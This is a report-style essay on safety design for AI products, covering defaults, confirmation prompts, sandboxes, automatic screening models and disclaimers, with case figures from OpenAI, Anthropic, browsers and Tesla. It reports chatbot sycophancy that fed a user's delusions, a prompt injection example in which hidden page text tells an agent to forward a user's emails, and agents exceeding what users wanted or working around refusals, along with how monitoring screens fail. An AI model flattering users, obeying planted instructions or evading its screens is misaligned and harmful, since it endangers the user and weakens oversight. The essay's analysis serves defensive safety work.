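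Adler also ran the transcripts through classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories. OpenAI had developed these with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to detect, among other things, sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

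These flags come from Adler's later analysis, so they don't prove that anyone at OpenAI saw a warning in May. Landymore notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether it was using the classifiers, and Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Before relying on the classifiers, a company would also need to know how often they flag harmless conversations, since a chatbot helping to plan a birthday party will also agree with most suggestions. But OpenAI had built a way to look for this problem, and it can protect users only if the company acts on the flags, for example by changing the model's replies or alerting a member of staff.

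### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI admitted in an August 2025 post that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025) reports a similar concern from Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude. In her view, chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that what they are saying has become absurd and correcting course.

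This happens partly because an LLM produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has agreed with a strange idea forty times, those agreements are part of the text it is continuing.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is about 1% over ten replies and 63% over 1,000. People who talk to a chatbot the longest therefore need it to be far more reliable than most people do, and they may also be the least able to notice a bad reply.

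OpenAI has since made several changes. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan to send conversations that show acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering and follows safety guidelines more consistently. This happens whichever model the user has selected. In October 2025, the company also updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and published these results:

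| Type of conversation | Earlier GPT-5, acceptable answers | Updated GPT-5, acceptable answers | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

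The improvement is probably real, but the first two columns exaggerate it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal answers. Those models were bound to score badly, and almost any different model would have done somewhat better. An automatic grader produced the percentages in those columns. The clinicians' comparison shows a smaller improvement, though over an older model, and the clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

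In May 2026, OpenAI added safety summaries. These are short notes about earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and can use in later conversations. A user in danger no longer has to explain the situation again in each new chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the May updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The work also covers only self-harm and violence. Brooks wasn't planning either, so the system might never have written a summary about him.

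In discussing the October figures, Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies tend to publish material that reflects well on them. Outside tests are a useful check. An article from McGill University describes one in which researchers in London acted out 16 scenarios of a user with delusions on eight models and found that some models protected the user better than others. However, each scenario lasted 12 turns, which is very short compared with three weeks.

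### Hostile pages and fake shops

When an agent reads a web page for its user, the page may contain instructions meant for the agent. For example, an attacker could use white text on a white background to tell the agent to forward the user's emails to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A model that ignores such instructions protects users from hidden text that even a careful, trained person couldn't see.

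In August 2025, Anthropic tested a version of Claude that works inside a web browser. Without extra protection, planted instructions succeeded in 23.6% of attempts, and the company's first safeguards cut this to 11.2%. In November, it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model on a different test and said this was still a meaningful risk. An attacker only has to write a hostile page once. If agents visited it a million times, a 1% success rate would mean 10,000 successful attacks.

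Some hostile pages deceive AI models without hiding anything. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test that sent nine models on a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models fell for a plainly fake deal on 37% of the trips. Claude Opus avoided it every time, so the other developers can't easily argue that the task is impossible. For a shopper who has handed over the whole purchase, the choice of model may matter more than any warning.

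Chatbots that only recommend shops have a similar weakness. In September 2026, a company called Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. It published the results in November. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that about 9% of the answers included a risky site, such as a shop impersonating the brand or selling suspected counterfeits. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, gives the breakdown of the answers that showed a risky site:

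| How the chatbot presented the site | Share of these answers |
|---|---|
| Recommended it as a place to shop | 57% |
| Mentioned it without comment | 34% |
| Warned the shopper away | 9% |

About 5% of the answers, or roughly 350, recommended a risky site. In one of them, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were authentic. The share rose to 16% for questions about a brand's regional websites, because the chatbots sometimes invented regional shops.

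Podqi has an interest in alarming results because its business, according to its own description on Venture Capital Access Online, is finding and removing sites that infringe a brand's rights. It also chose the brands, wrote the questions in advance and set the definition of "risky", which included abandoned web addresses that scammers might buy later but can't use to steal from anyone today. It didn't measure how many shoppers clicked or lost money. The share of risky answers also fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so the averages may already be out of date. Still, the choice of brands doesn't easily explain the lack of warnings.

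Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, advised shoppers to verify the source before entering their card details. This is good advice, but it leaves the checking to the user, and a third of the people in the trivia experiment never opened an ordinary website to check an answer. The chatbot could instead compare each address with a list of official shops before showing it, and leave out any site it can't confirm. Small brands would need care because they are harder to verify, and a strict filter might hide an honest shop.

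### A button marked "Share"

Product settings can also fail when the default is safe. In 2025, users of ChatGPT and Meta AI made private conversations public.

ChatGPT conversations were private by default. When a user pressed "Share", a small window opened with an option to create a link they could send to other people. The window also contained a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller, lighter text underneath explaining that the chat could then appear in web searches. The box was unticked by default, and ticking it let search engines list the page.

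At the end of July 2025, Fast Company reported that a Google search turned up nearly 4,500 shared conversations, some of them about mental health and other very personal matters. OpenAI removed the option almost at once. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the feature had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident. OpenAI also worked to remove the pages from search results, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already saved.

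Meta's app, released that April, had a public feed called Discover. After a conversation, the user could press a share button, which opened a preview, and then press "Post". The conversation appeared in the feed, often under a name or photograph that identified the user. By June, journalists had found posts about medical problems and legal troubles, and some that gave home addresses. Meta replied that conversations were private unless people chose to post them, and later added a notice that posts are public.

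The companies were right that both products were private by default and that making a conversation public took two deliberate steps. Nobody knows how many people took those steps by mistake, and some of the odder posts in Meta's feed may have been jokes. But it seems unlikely that many people wanted strangers to read about their illnesses. On a phone, "share" usually means sending something to a specific person, so a user could press both buttons without noticing that they were posting publicly.

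A safe default therefore isn't enough if users can override it with what looks like an everyday action. OpenAI followed the hierarchy of controls by removing the hazard, while Meta chose to warn users. OpenAI's approach meant losing a feature, but few people are likely to have missed it.

### An optional part of a recall

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after the investigation into Autopilot, but one of the five changes it made to improve safety was off by default. Owners had to opt in to that change and could undo it, as news reports suggested and US regulators' documents confirm.

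That change dealt with a problem NHTSA had found in its investigation, in which drivers accidentally overrode the steering and the cruise control kept running. Drivers had been starting Autopilot with two pulls of a lever, and Tesla added an option to start it with one. With this option on, overriding the steering also cancelled the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver was more likely to realise that the system was off.

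NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, states that the option wasn't the default on cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and they could turn it off just as easily. The agency's testers found that they could change it while driving. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that Tesla had acknowledged that part of the remedy was optional and easy to reverse. The letter doesn't describe any such choice for the other four changes, which included larger alerts and closer monitoring just after Autopilot starts.

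By January 2026, Tesla had applied the remedy to 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But an optional feature can be installed in every car and switched on in very few. Safety depends on how many cars have the option switched on, and NHTSA asked Tesla for that number for each week.

NHTSA also asked why the option wasn't the default. Tesla may have had a good reason, since changing what a lever does in two million cars overnight could confuse drivers who expect a single pull to start only the cruise control. But an owner who finds a safety option switched off may assume the manufacturer doesn't consider it important.

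When the agency opened its inquiry in April 2024, it had identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software, five of which followed the accidental-override pattern. Without knowing how far these cars had driven, we can't tell whether the recall reduced the crash rate. According to the letter, Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after Autopilot starts. A company can change a default through a software update, so a safety case that relies on a default should specify who may change it and what they must test first.

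### Who sets the default, and who turns it off

No default suits everyone. A nurse wants to look up a dose without being questioned, and a novelist may want a chatbot to play a deluded character convincingly. According to OpenAI's August 2025 post, the company used to specify one ideal behaviour for all users, then began adding protections for those it knew to be under 18. For everyone else, it makes sense to set the default for the person who has the most to lose and is least likely to change it, since the nurse can find a setting in a minute but someone in the middle of a delusion won't turn on protection against it.

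Companies also have commercial reasons for choosing a default. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case. Companies that make chatbots are tempted to make them please users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was partly shaped by users' thumbs-up ratings and had done well in user trials. It flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. This can happen without bad intentions, because people often like agreement, and a team that trains a model on their approval will tend to get more agreement.

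Users may also reject a safer default. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 and removed its older models, many paying customers protested, and within days the company gave them back GPT-4o. Clinicians later found that GPT-4o gave more undesired answers about mental health than GPT-5. By January 2026, OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users used GPT-4o each day. This suggests that a default can strongly influence which model people use, although free users had no choice. But 0.1% of 800 million users is 800,000 people, probably including many of those most attached to the old model.

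People are especially likely to turn off safeguards that keep interrupting them. Researchers at IIHS checked nearly 1,000 cars brought to dealers for service. The system that warns of a collision ahead was switched on in 93% of them, but the system that helps drivers stay in their lane was on in only 51%. Collision warnings are rare, whereas lane warnings can sound several times on an ordinary trip.

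The people who switch a safeguard off may be those who need it most. Suppose that 10% of users turn one off, and that each of them faces five times the danger of an ordinary user. The safeguard covers 90% of people but only 64% of the danger. A company should therefore find out who is switching it off and why. If false alarms are the reason, the company can make the safeguard more accurate. If a mistake could kill someone, as with the emergency braking that Ford let drivers disable while using BlueCruise, the company can prevent users from turning the safeguard off.

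## Friction: confirmations, delays and lockouts

A default doesn't work for every decision, because the right choice sometimes changes from one occasion to the next. An agent that deletes a folder of old photos may be doing what its user wants or destroying the only copies. Many products handle such cases with friction, which is a step the user must complete before continuing, such as a confirmation, a delay or a lockout.

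Designers hope that friction will interrupt a habit, so that somebody who has clicked "OK" all morning looks at the screen. A delay also buys time for second thoughts, and a question with no preselected answer forces a choice on people who would otherwise never make one. The steps vary a lot in what they demand, and people in a hurry can get round most of them:

| What the user must do | Example | What a hurried person does |
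|---|---|---|
| Click | Approve an agent's request to delete a file | Clicks without reading |
| Type | Enter a project's name before deleting it | Copies and pastes the name |
| Wait | Watch a button stay grey for ten seconds | Looks at something else, then clicks |
| Guess first | Answer a question before seeing the AI's answer | Enters anything |
| Find a second person | Have a colleague sign off a large payment | Picks a colleague who won't ask questions |

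A lockout is a longer wait, like the one that kept Tesla drivers from using Autopilot for the rest of a trip. Requiring a second person's approval probably offers the best protection, but someone using an agent at home rarely has another person available, so consumer products mostly rely on the user clicking to confirm.

### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Web browsers provide the best evidence on what a click achieves. When a browser suspects that a page is dangerous, it covers the page with a warning, and the user can either leave or click through. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted what people did with 25.4 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary browsing:

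| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be impersonating another (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify a secure connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These results are better than most security experts expected at the time. In earlier laboratory studies, more than half of the participants had often clicked through the warnings, partly because they felt safe there and wanted to finish the task. In the field, five of the six warnings stopped most people who saw them.

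People may have ignored SSL warnings more often because so many are false alarms. Google's list of harmful and phishing sites is almost always accurate, whereas a badly configured server or a hotel's Wi-Fi login page can trigger an SSL warning when there is no attack. Chrome users also clicked through the most common type of SSL warning 82% of the time, compared with 57% for a rarer type, which is consistent with people ignoring the warnings they see most.

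Part of the gap between the browsers arises because Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one suspicious site but visits a second site nine times, accepting every warning. Firefox would show two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten and record 90% for the same behavior. A company that reports how often users approve something also needs to report how often it asked.

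Adding clicks made surprisingly little difference. Chrome users dismissed warnings about harmful software more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox required one. Passing Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84% of the users who made the first two also made the third. Once people have decided to continue, another button mostly delays them by a second.

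Technical skill didn't reliably help either. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through Firefox's phishing warning 35% of the time, compared with 9% of Windows users, even though Linux doesn't protect against phishing. Windows users clicked through Chrome's warning about harmful software more often than Linux users did, so skill can't be the whole explanation.

*Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes how Google then redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. The team replaced a paragraph about certificates with "Your connection is not private" and one short sentence about what an attacker might steal. A bright blue button took the user back to safety, and the link for continuing was hidden behind the word "Advanced". After the 2014 release, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

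The team had also hoped that people would understand the new warning, but reported that it had failed to achieve this. In 7,537 survey responses, comprehension stayed low for every version, including rival browsers' warnings. The redesign protected millions of people who still didn't know what the danger was. It worked much like a default, by making the safe choice look like the obvious one. A company could use the same technique to get people to click past a warning quickly, by making "Approve" the bright button.

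### Why people stop looking

Habituation, the fading of a person's response to a repeated signal, starts quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three showings.

Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, used a brain scanner to measure how people's responses to security warnings change with repetition. They showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots, each six times in random order. Over the six showings, activity fell steadily in regions that process images, among others, and rose in regions associated with mind-wandering. Warnings produced a stronger response than ordinary screenshots in a few regions, but the response there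 faded in much the same way for both. This suggests that a more alarming design strengthens the initial response to a warning but doesn't stop it from fading. However, the participants were mostly young men lying in a scanner with no decision to make.

Much of this fading is sensible, since nobody needs to read the same message six times. But an agent's requests look alike even when their contents differ. The fortieth confirmation box may look just like the previous thirty-nine and contain the one command that wipes a disk.

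### Approving an agent's requests

Agents for the public already depend on confirmation boxes. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's agent to ask permission before it buys something. The most detailed figures come from coding agents, which write and run software on the user's computer. Before a coding agent runs a command that could change something, it traditionally shows the user the command and waits for them to approve or refuse it.

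Users nearly always approve confirmation requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for its coding agent, Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. It is more telling that the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. People evidently can read what an agent proposes when the proposal comes up once, is in plain language, and concerns something they care about.

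Anthropic tested whether users catch dangerous permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

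An automatic screen, a separate model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 1,053 commands, the tester stopped only six that the screen missed. If both had checked every command, they would have caught 89.6%, so human review would have added about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells the screen as part of its product, and it published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts. The testers were also working on somebody else's project, where a disaster would not have harmed them, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have clicked fast from the start. People might do better with their own files, but they would have to do several times better before a safety case could rely on them. The decline within a session is also consistent with earlier research on browser warnings.

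People do much better when they know they are looking for threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which the player approves or refuses an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. However, about a third of the commands were dangerous, which gave players good reason to stay alert. Some of those who caught every threat did so partly by refusing safe commands too. Even under these conditions, 7% of players approved every command.

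Approval fatigue also makes a company's logs misleading. An unread approval looks the same as a considered one, so the company can report that a human authorised every action even when nobody made a decision. After an accident, the same click can make the user look responsible for it.

### Ways to ask less often

If people read only a few permission requests, designers have to make sure most actions don't need one. The simplest way is a sandbox, a restricted workspace in which an agent can read and change only certain files and can't reach the wider internet without permission. The agent can work freely inside because it can do only limited damage. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports that at Cursor, which makes a code editor, sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than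 unsandboxed ones.

A fixed boundary matters even more for people who can't judge a request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company launched Claude Code with permission requests because a typical user was a developer who could read commands. It didn't expect users of Cowork, its agent for general office work, to evaluate a line of code that deletes every temporary file, so it gave the agent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can see only the folder the user has chosen. The user can also let the agent edit files there but not delete them. This follows the order of controls, since the boundary protects people whether or not they are paying attention. It doesn't protect files inside the folder if the user has allowed deletion.

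An automatic screen can handle an agent's requests to act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of the screen in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with 10,000 actions inside the company. All but 720 stayed in the sandbox, and under the old system each of those 720 would have interrupted somebody. The screen approved 713 and refused seven. In four of the seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and the other three reached a person.

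The company uses a separate model for this because the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may try to work around a refusal. Anthropic goes further and hides the agent's explanations from its screening model, so that they can't lead that model to a bad decision.

Screens also make mistakes. An early version of Anthropic's screen let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. It usually classified the action as dangerous, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a project hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that switching to the screen is arguably a step backwards for a person who really checks every action.

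The company made the screen the default for most individual users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same for most of its apps. For dangerous changes to live systems, it still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

Undo is a good alternative when an action is reversible. Claude Code doesn't screen edits to files inside a project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Similarly, a deleted photo can stay in a bin for 30 days. Users then only have to notice that their photos have gone, rather than foresee the damage from a line of text when asked to approve the deletion. Some people won't notice within 30 days, and undo is no use once an agent has sent a password to a stranger.

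A spending limit caps the harm from an uncaught error. If a shopping agent can spend only £50 a day without permission, a fake shop can take £50 from a user who never reads anything. The limit has to be low enough to matter and high enough that the user doesn't immediately raise it.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) combines these ideas into a rule that agents should carry out low-risk actions alone, ask for confirmation of medium-risk ones and require independent verification for high-risk ones. The paper presents no new data, but the evidence on habituation supports limiting confirmation requests to the few actions that need them. Sorting actions by risk is harder than the rule suggests, because sending an email is trivial if it goes to the user's own address but irreversible if it goes to 5,000 customers.

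### A hundred requests or two

Suppose an agent asks permission 100 times a day, and one of those requests is dangerous. Its user approves 97 without reading them and refuses the other three roughly at random. Over 100 days, the agent will make 100 dangerous requests, and the user will stop about three of them.

In a second design, a filter picks the two most suspicious actions each day, and the user is asked only about those. If the dangerous action is one of the two on 90% of days, and a user who reads a request recognises the danger 80% of the time, the user stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the dangerous actions.

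That looks like a triumph for asking less often, but the result changes completely with the assumptions:

| Design | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100 requests a day, 97% approved unread | 3 |
| 100 requests a day, all read | 80 |
| 2 requests a day, both read | 72 |
| 2 requests a day, with users as alert as Anthropic's testers early in a session (17%) | 15 |
| 2 requests a day, chosen at random, both read | 2 |
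| No requests, the screen blocks its two suspects | 90 |

A user who read everything would do slightly better with 100 requests than with two. Showing only two works better only if their rarity makes people read them. The screening also has to be good, because two requests chosen at random are useless however carefully the user reads them.

It is uncertain whether people would read two requests a day. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even before they had time to get tired, which is discouraging, but almost all of the requests they saw were harmless. In the two-a-day design, 90 out of 200 requests would concern a real danger, which is closer to the conditions in Wauters's game. If users did as well as the players in that game, they would stop about 60 of the 100.

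Real dangers are probably much rarer than one action in 100. If the rate were one in 10,000, the same user would see about 200 requests for each real danger, and would again have good reason to stop reading them. A company should therefore send fewer requests as its agent gets safer, rather than fix the number at two a day.

Blocking the two suspect actions each day without asking the user stops 90 out of 100 dangerous actions, more than any other option. Asking the user about flagged actions can only let some of the dangerous ones through. Asking is still useful because blocking every flagged action would also stop 110 harmless ones over the 100 days, some of which the user needs. Anthropic has compromised by making a few categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outside address, impossible to approve in the ordinary way. To allow one of these, the user has to leave the automatic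 mode or run the command personally.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

A chatbot's answer doesn't perform an action, such as a deletion, that the user could be asked to confirm. Friction therefore has to affect how the user thinks, and researchers have tried to make people form their own view before they accept the AI's answer.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos began much of this work in 2021 with an experiment in which 199 people had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it. People who faced one of these obstacles accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the first group.

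Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who are probably not the users of concern in a safety case.

Deciding first may also make people stubborn. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

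Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a larger trial with LLM advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and then answered again. Because the control group also answered alone first, the trial can't show whether that step helps, only whether what the researchers added afterwards does.

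One addition hid the model's conclusion. The model gave its reasoning but left the user to work out which answer it supported, or to do the final calculation. In both tasks, people who got this version were better at sticking to their own answer when the advice was bad. They also took significantly longer. In the jar task, they were more likely to ignore good advice too, by the loosest measure of whether someone had followed it.

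None of the additions made people significantly more accurate than the plain advice did. On the logic questions, participants' overall accuracy rose from 36% to 46% after they saw the advice. If they had always known whether to trust the model or themselves, they would have reached 62%.

A forced pause looks less worthwhile for a good chatbot than for the one in the trial. Suppose the pause makes people reject an extra 20% of wrong answers and an extra 10% of right ones. If half of the answers are wrong, then for every 100 answers users avoid ten errors and reject five good answers. If only 5% are wrong, they avoid one error and reject nine or ten good answers. That can still be worthwhile if the error would lead to an overdose and the good answers were recipes. For most questions it isn't, so products should force a pause only where a mistake would be serious.

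### "Is this a good time for a break?"

Some friction is meant to interrupt long chatbot sessions. In August 2025, OpenAI added a message to ChatGPT that tells users they have been chatting for a while and suggests a break. Users can press a button to keep chatting. Character.AI had already introduced a notification after an hour, and a California law now requires companion chatbot operators to show a break reminder at least every three hours to users they know are children.

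OpenAI did not say in its announcement or its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations how many people stopped when they saw the message, or whether those who did were better off. A 2015 study of online gambling by Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths offers a rough comparison. It examined a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on a slot machine. With a simple message, 0.67% of players stopped at once. With a version that told players how unusual such long sessions were and corrected some common misconceptions about luck, 1.39% did.

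Gamblers who have just played 1,000 games are unusually determined, and a person planning a holiday with ChatGPT may welcome a suggestion to take a break. But the people at greatest risk from long conversations are determined too. An hourly reminder would have reached Allan Brooks roughly 300 times, by which point he would have stopped noticing it, and a man who thinks the world depends on him is unlikely to stop for a rest. The reminder also depends only on elapsed time. OpenAI's safety summaries and its switch to a more careful model respond to what the person is saying, which seems a better reason to interrupt.

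A firmer measure would be a lockout that ends the session for an hour or a night. It would stop Brooks, at least on that product, but it would also stop a student with an essay due in the morning. It could also cut off somebody in distress from the only help they had sought, so a company would have to test it very carefully.

### Where impatient users go

The strongest argument against friction is that users may switch from a product that keeps interrupting them to one that doesn't but has weaker safeguards, leaving them less safe than before.

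Trębacz and colleagues write that frequent approval requests frustrated users of coding agents into switching to Full Access, a mode in which the sandbox no longer restricts the agent. Others wrote rules that approved whole groups of commands in advance, including every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything. At Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

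Both companies profit from agents that run longer without stopping, so they have a reason to emphasise how badly the old system worked. The figures are still hard to dismiss, because people don't write rules to avoid something they find useful.

Some people who turn off approvals still supervise the agent. According to The Decoder's account of an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic reports that experienced users do so about twice as often, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They monitor the work as a whole instead of checking every step. This may suit a programmer who can tell when an agent is going wrong, but it would be risky for most of the public.

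There is much less evidence that friction drives people to a competitor. Chrome's market share kept growing after the 2014 redesign made risky sites harder to reach, though people choose a browser for many reasons and rival browsers had warnings too. Users who reject 39% of an agent's plans are willing to stop and read when they see a reason to.

A company can't tell from its own accident figures whether a new confirmation step makes the public safer, because those figures leave out accidents among users who switch to other products. Suppose the step halves the harm among users who stay but drives 20% of them to a product three times as dangerous as the old version. If the original harm was 1, the total is now 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, so the public is no safer, although the company's own accident figures have fallen by 60%. If only 10% leave, total harm falls by a quarter.

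The easiest way to keep those people is to remove interruptions that protect nobody. When agents generate too many mundane requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide advises customers to adjust the sandbox first, so that ordinary work fits inside it, and to avoid broad rules that erase the boundary. Where a confirmation prevents serious harm, an industry standard or a law can require it of every product, so impatient users have fewer careless alternatives to switch to.

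## Disclosure during use: disclaimers, confidence and reminders

In-context disclosure is safety information shown during use, at the point where it matters, without stopping the user. The most familiar example is the disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes, but links to sources, phrases such as "I'm not sure" and reminders that a chatbot isn't human also count. Companies like disclosure because it is cheap and annoys almost nobody. Impatient users can ignore a line of text under a chatbot's answer, so it gives them no reason to switch products. Several governments now require disclosure, but like any warning, it protects people only if they act on it.

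### From a notice to a checked dose

Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take too many painkillers, and a notice beside the answer advises them to check the dose on the packet. The notice prevents harm only if the user gets through five steps:

| What the user has to do | Share of the remaining users who do it | Users left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| See the notice | 80% | 80 |
| Understand it | 90% | 72 |
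| Believe that it applies to them | 80% | 58 |
| Remember it when they open the packet | 70% | 40 |
| Check the dose | 60% | 24 |

These figures are invented. None of them looks alarming, but together they mean that three-quarters of the users never check. Designers tend to work on getting a notice seen, because making it bigger is easy. But if everyone saw this notice, the number who check would rise only from 24 to 30. If everyone who remembered it checked, the number would rise to 40, so the company might gain more by making the check easier, perhaps by displaying the official leaflet next to the answer.

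A user can also check an answer and still miss the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle wrong answers from AI, distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding, and deciding whether to rely on it. Most of the studies reviewed measured only reliance, so it is often unclear at which stage a disclosure failed. In the trivia experiment described earlier, people who opened more websites were not noticeably more accurate. If only half of the checks in the painkiller example found the error, the notice would protect 12 people in 100.

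### A footer, a notice or a phrase

*AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, quotes ChatGPT's footer from January 2026: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." The same footer appeared under good and bad answers, so it couldn't help anyone decide which ones to check.

A notice on selected answers can be much more informative than a footer under every answer. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 answers are dangerous. If all of them have the same footer, the user knows only that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. If the company instead puts a notice on 200 answers, including eight of the ten dangerous ones, an answer with a notice has a 1 in 25 chance of being dangerous, which is a good reason to check it. But the user will still find nothing wrong 24 times out of 25 and may eventually stop checking. They may also assume that answers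 without a notice are safe, although two of those are dangerous.

The model can also express doubt in the answer itself, for example by starting with "I'm not sure". This is harder to miss, because anyone who reads the answer also reads the doubt. It doesn't help the tired pharmacist who copies down only the number, and it depends on the model being able to estimate, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong.

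### Warnings about mistakes

Greussing and colleagues tested a general disclaimer on 508 people in Germany in October 2023. Everyone read a conversation in which an invented chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. Participants' existing attitudes towards chatbots mattered far more than the disclaimer, which had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information.

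Failure to read the disclaimer doesn't seem to explain the results, which barely changed when the researchers left out the 55% of participants who failed a check at the end. A weakness of the experiment is that everything ChatAI told people was correct. Participants who went on trusting it made no mistake, so the study can't show whether a disclaimer helps people reject a wrong answer.

Other studies come closer to that question, but their results are also poor. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The standard warning about mistakes made no difference to how they took its advice. In another experiment, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they then read. The trial with logic questions and jars of jellybeans, discussed under friction, also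 tested a permanent disclaimer. The disclaimer reduced overreliance in some tests, but people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad.

According to the review, general warnings, which are among the easiest disclosures for an organisation to add, have the weakest and most mixed effects. The review found very few studies of chatbots that organisations offer to real customers, so this conclusion rests mostly on quizzes, simulations and similar tasks.

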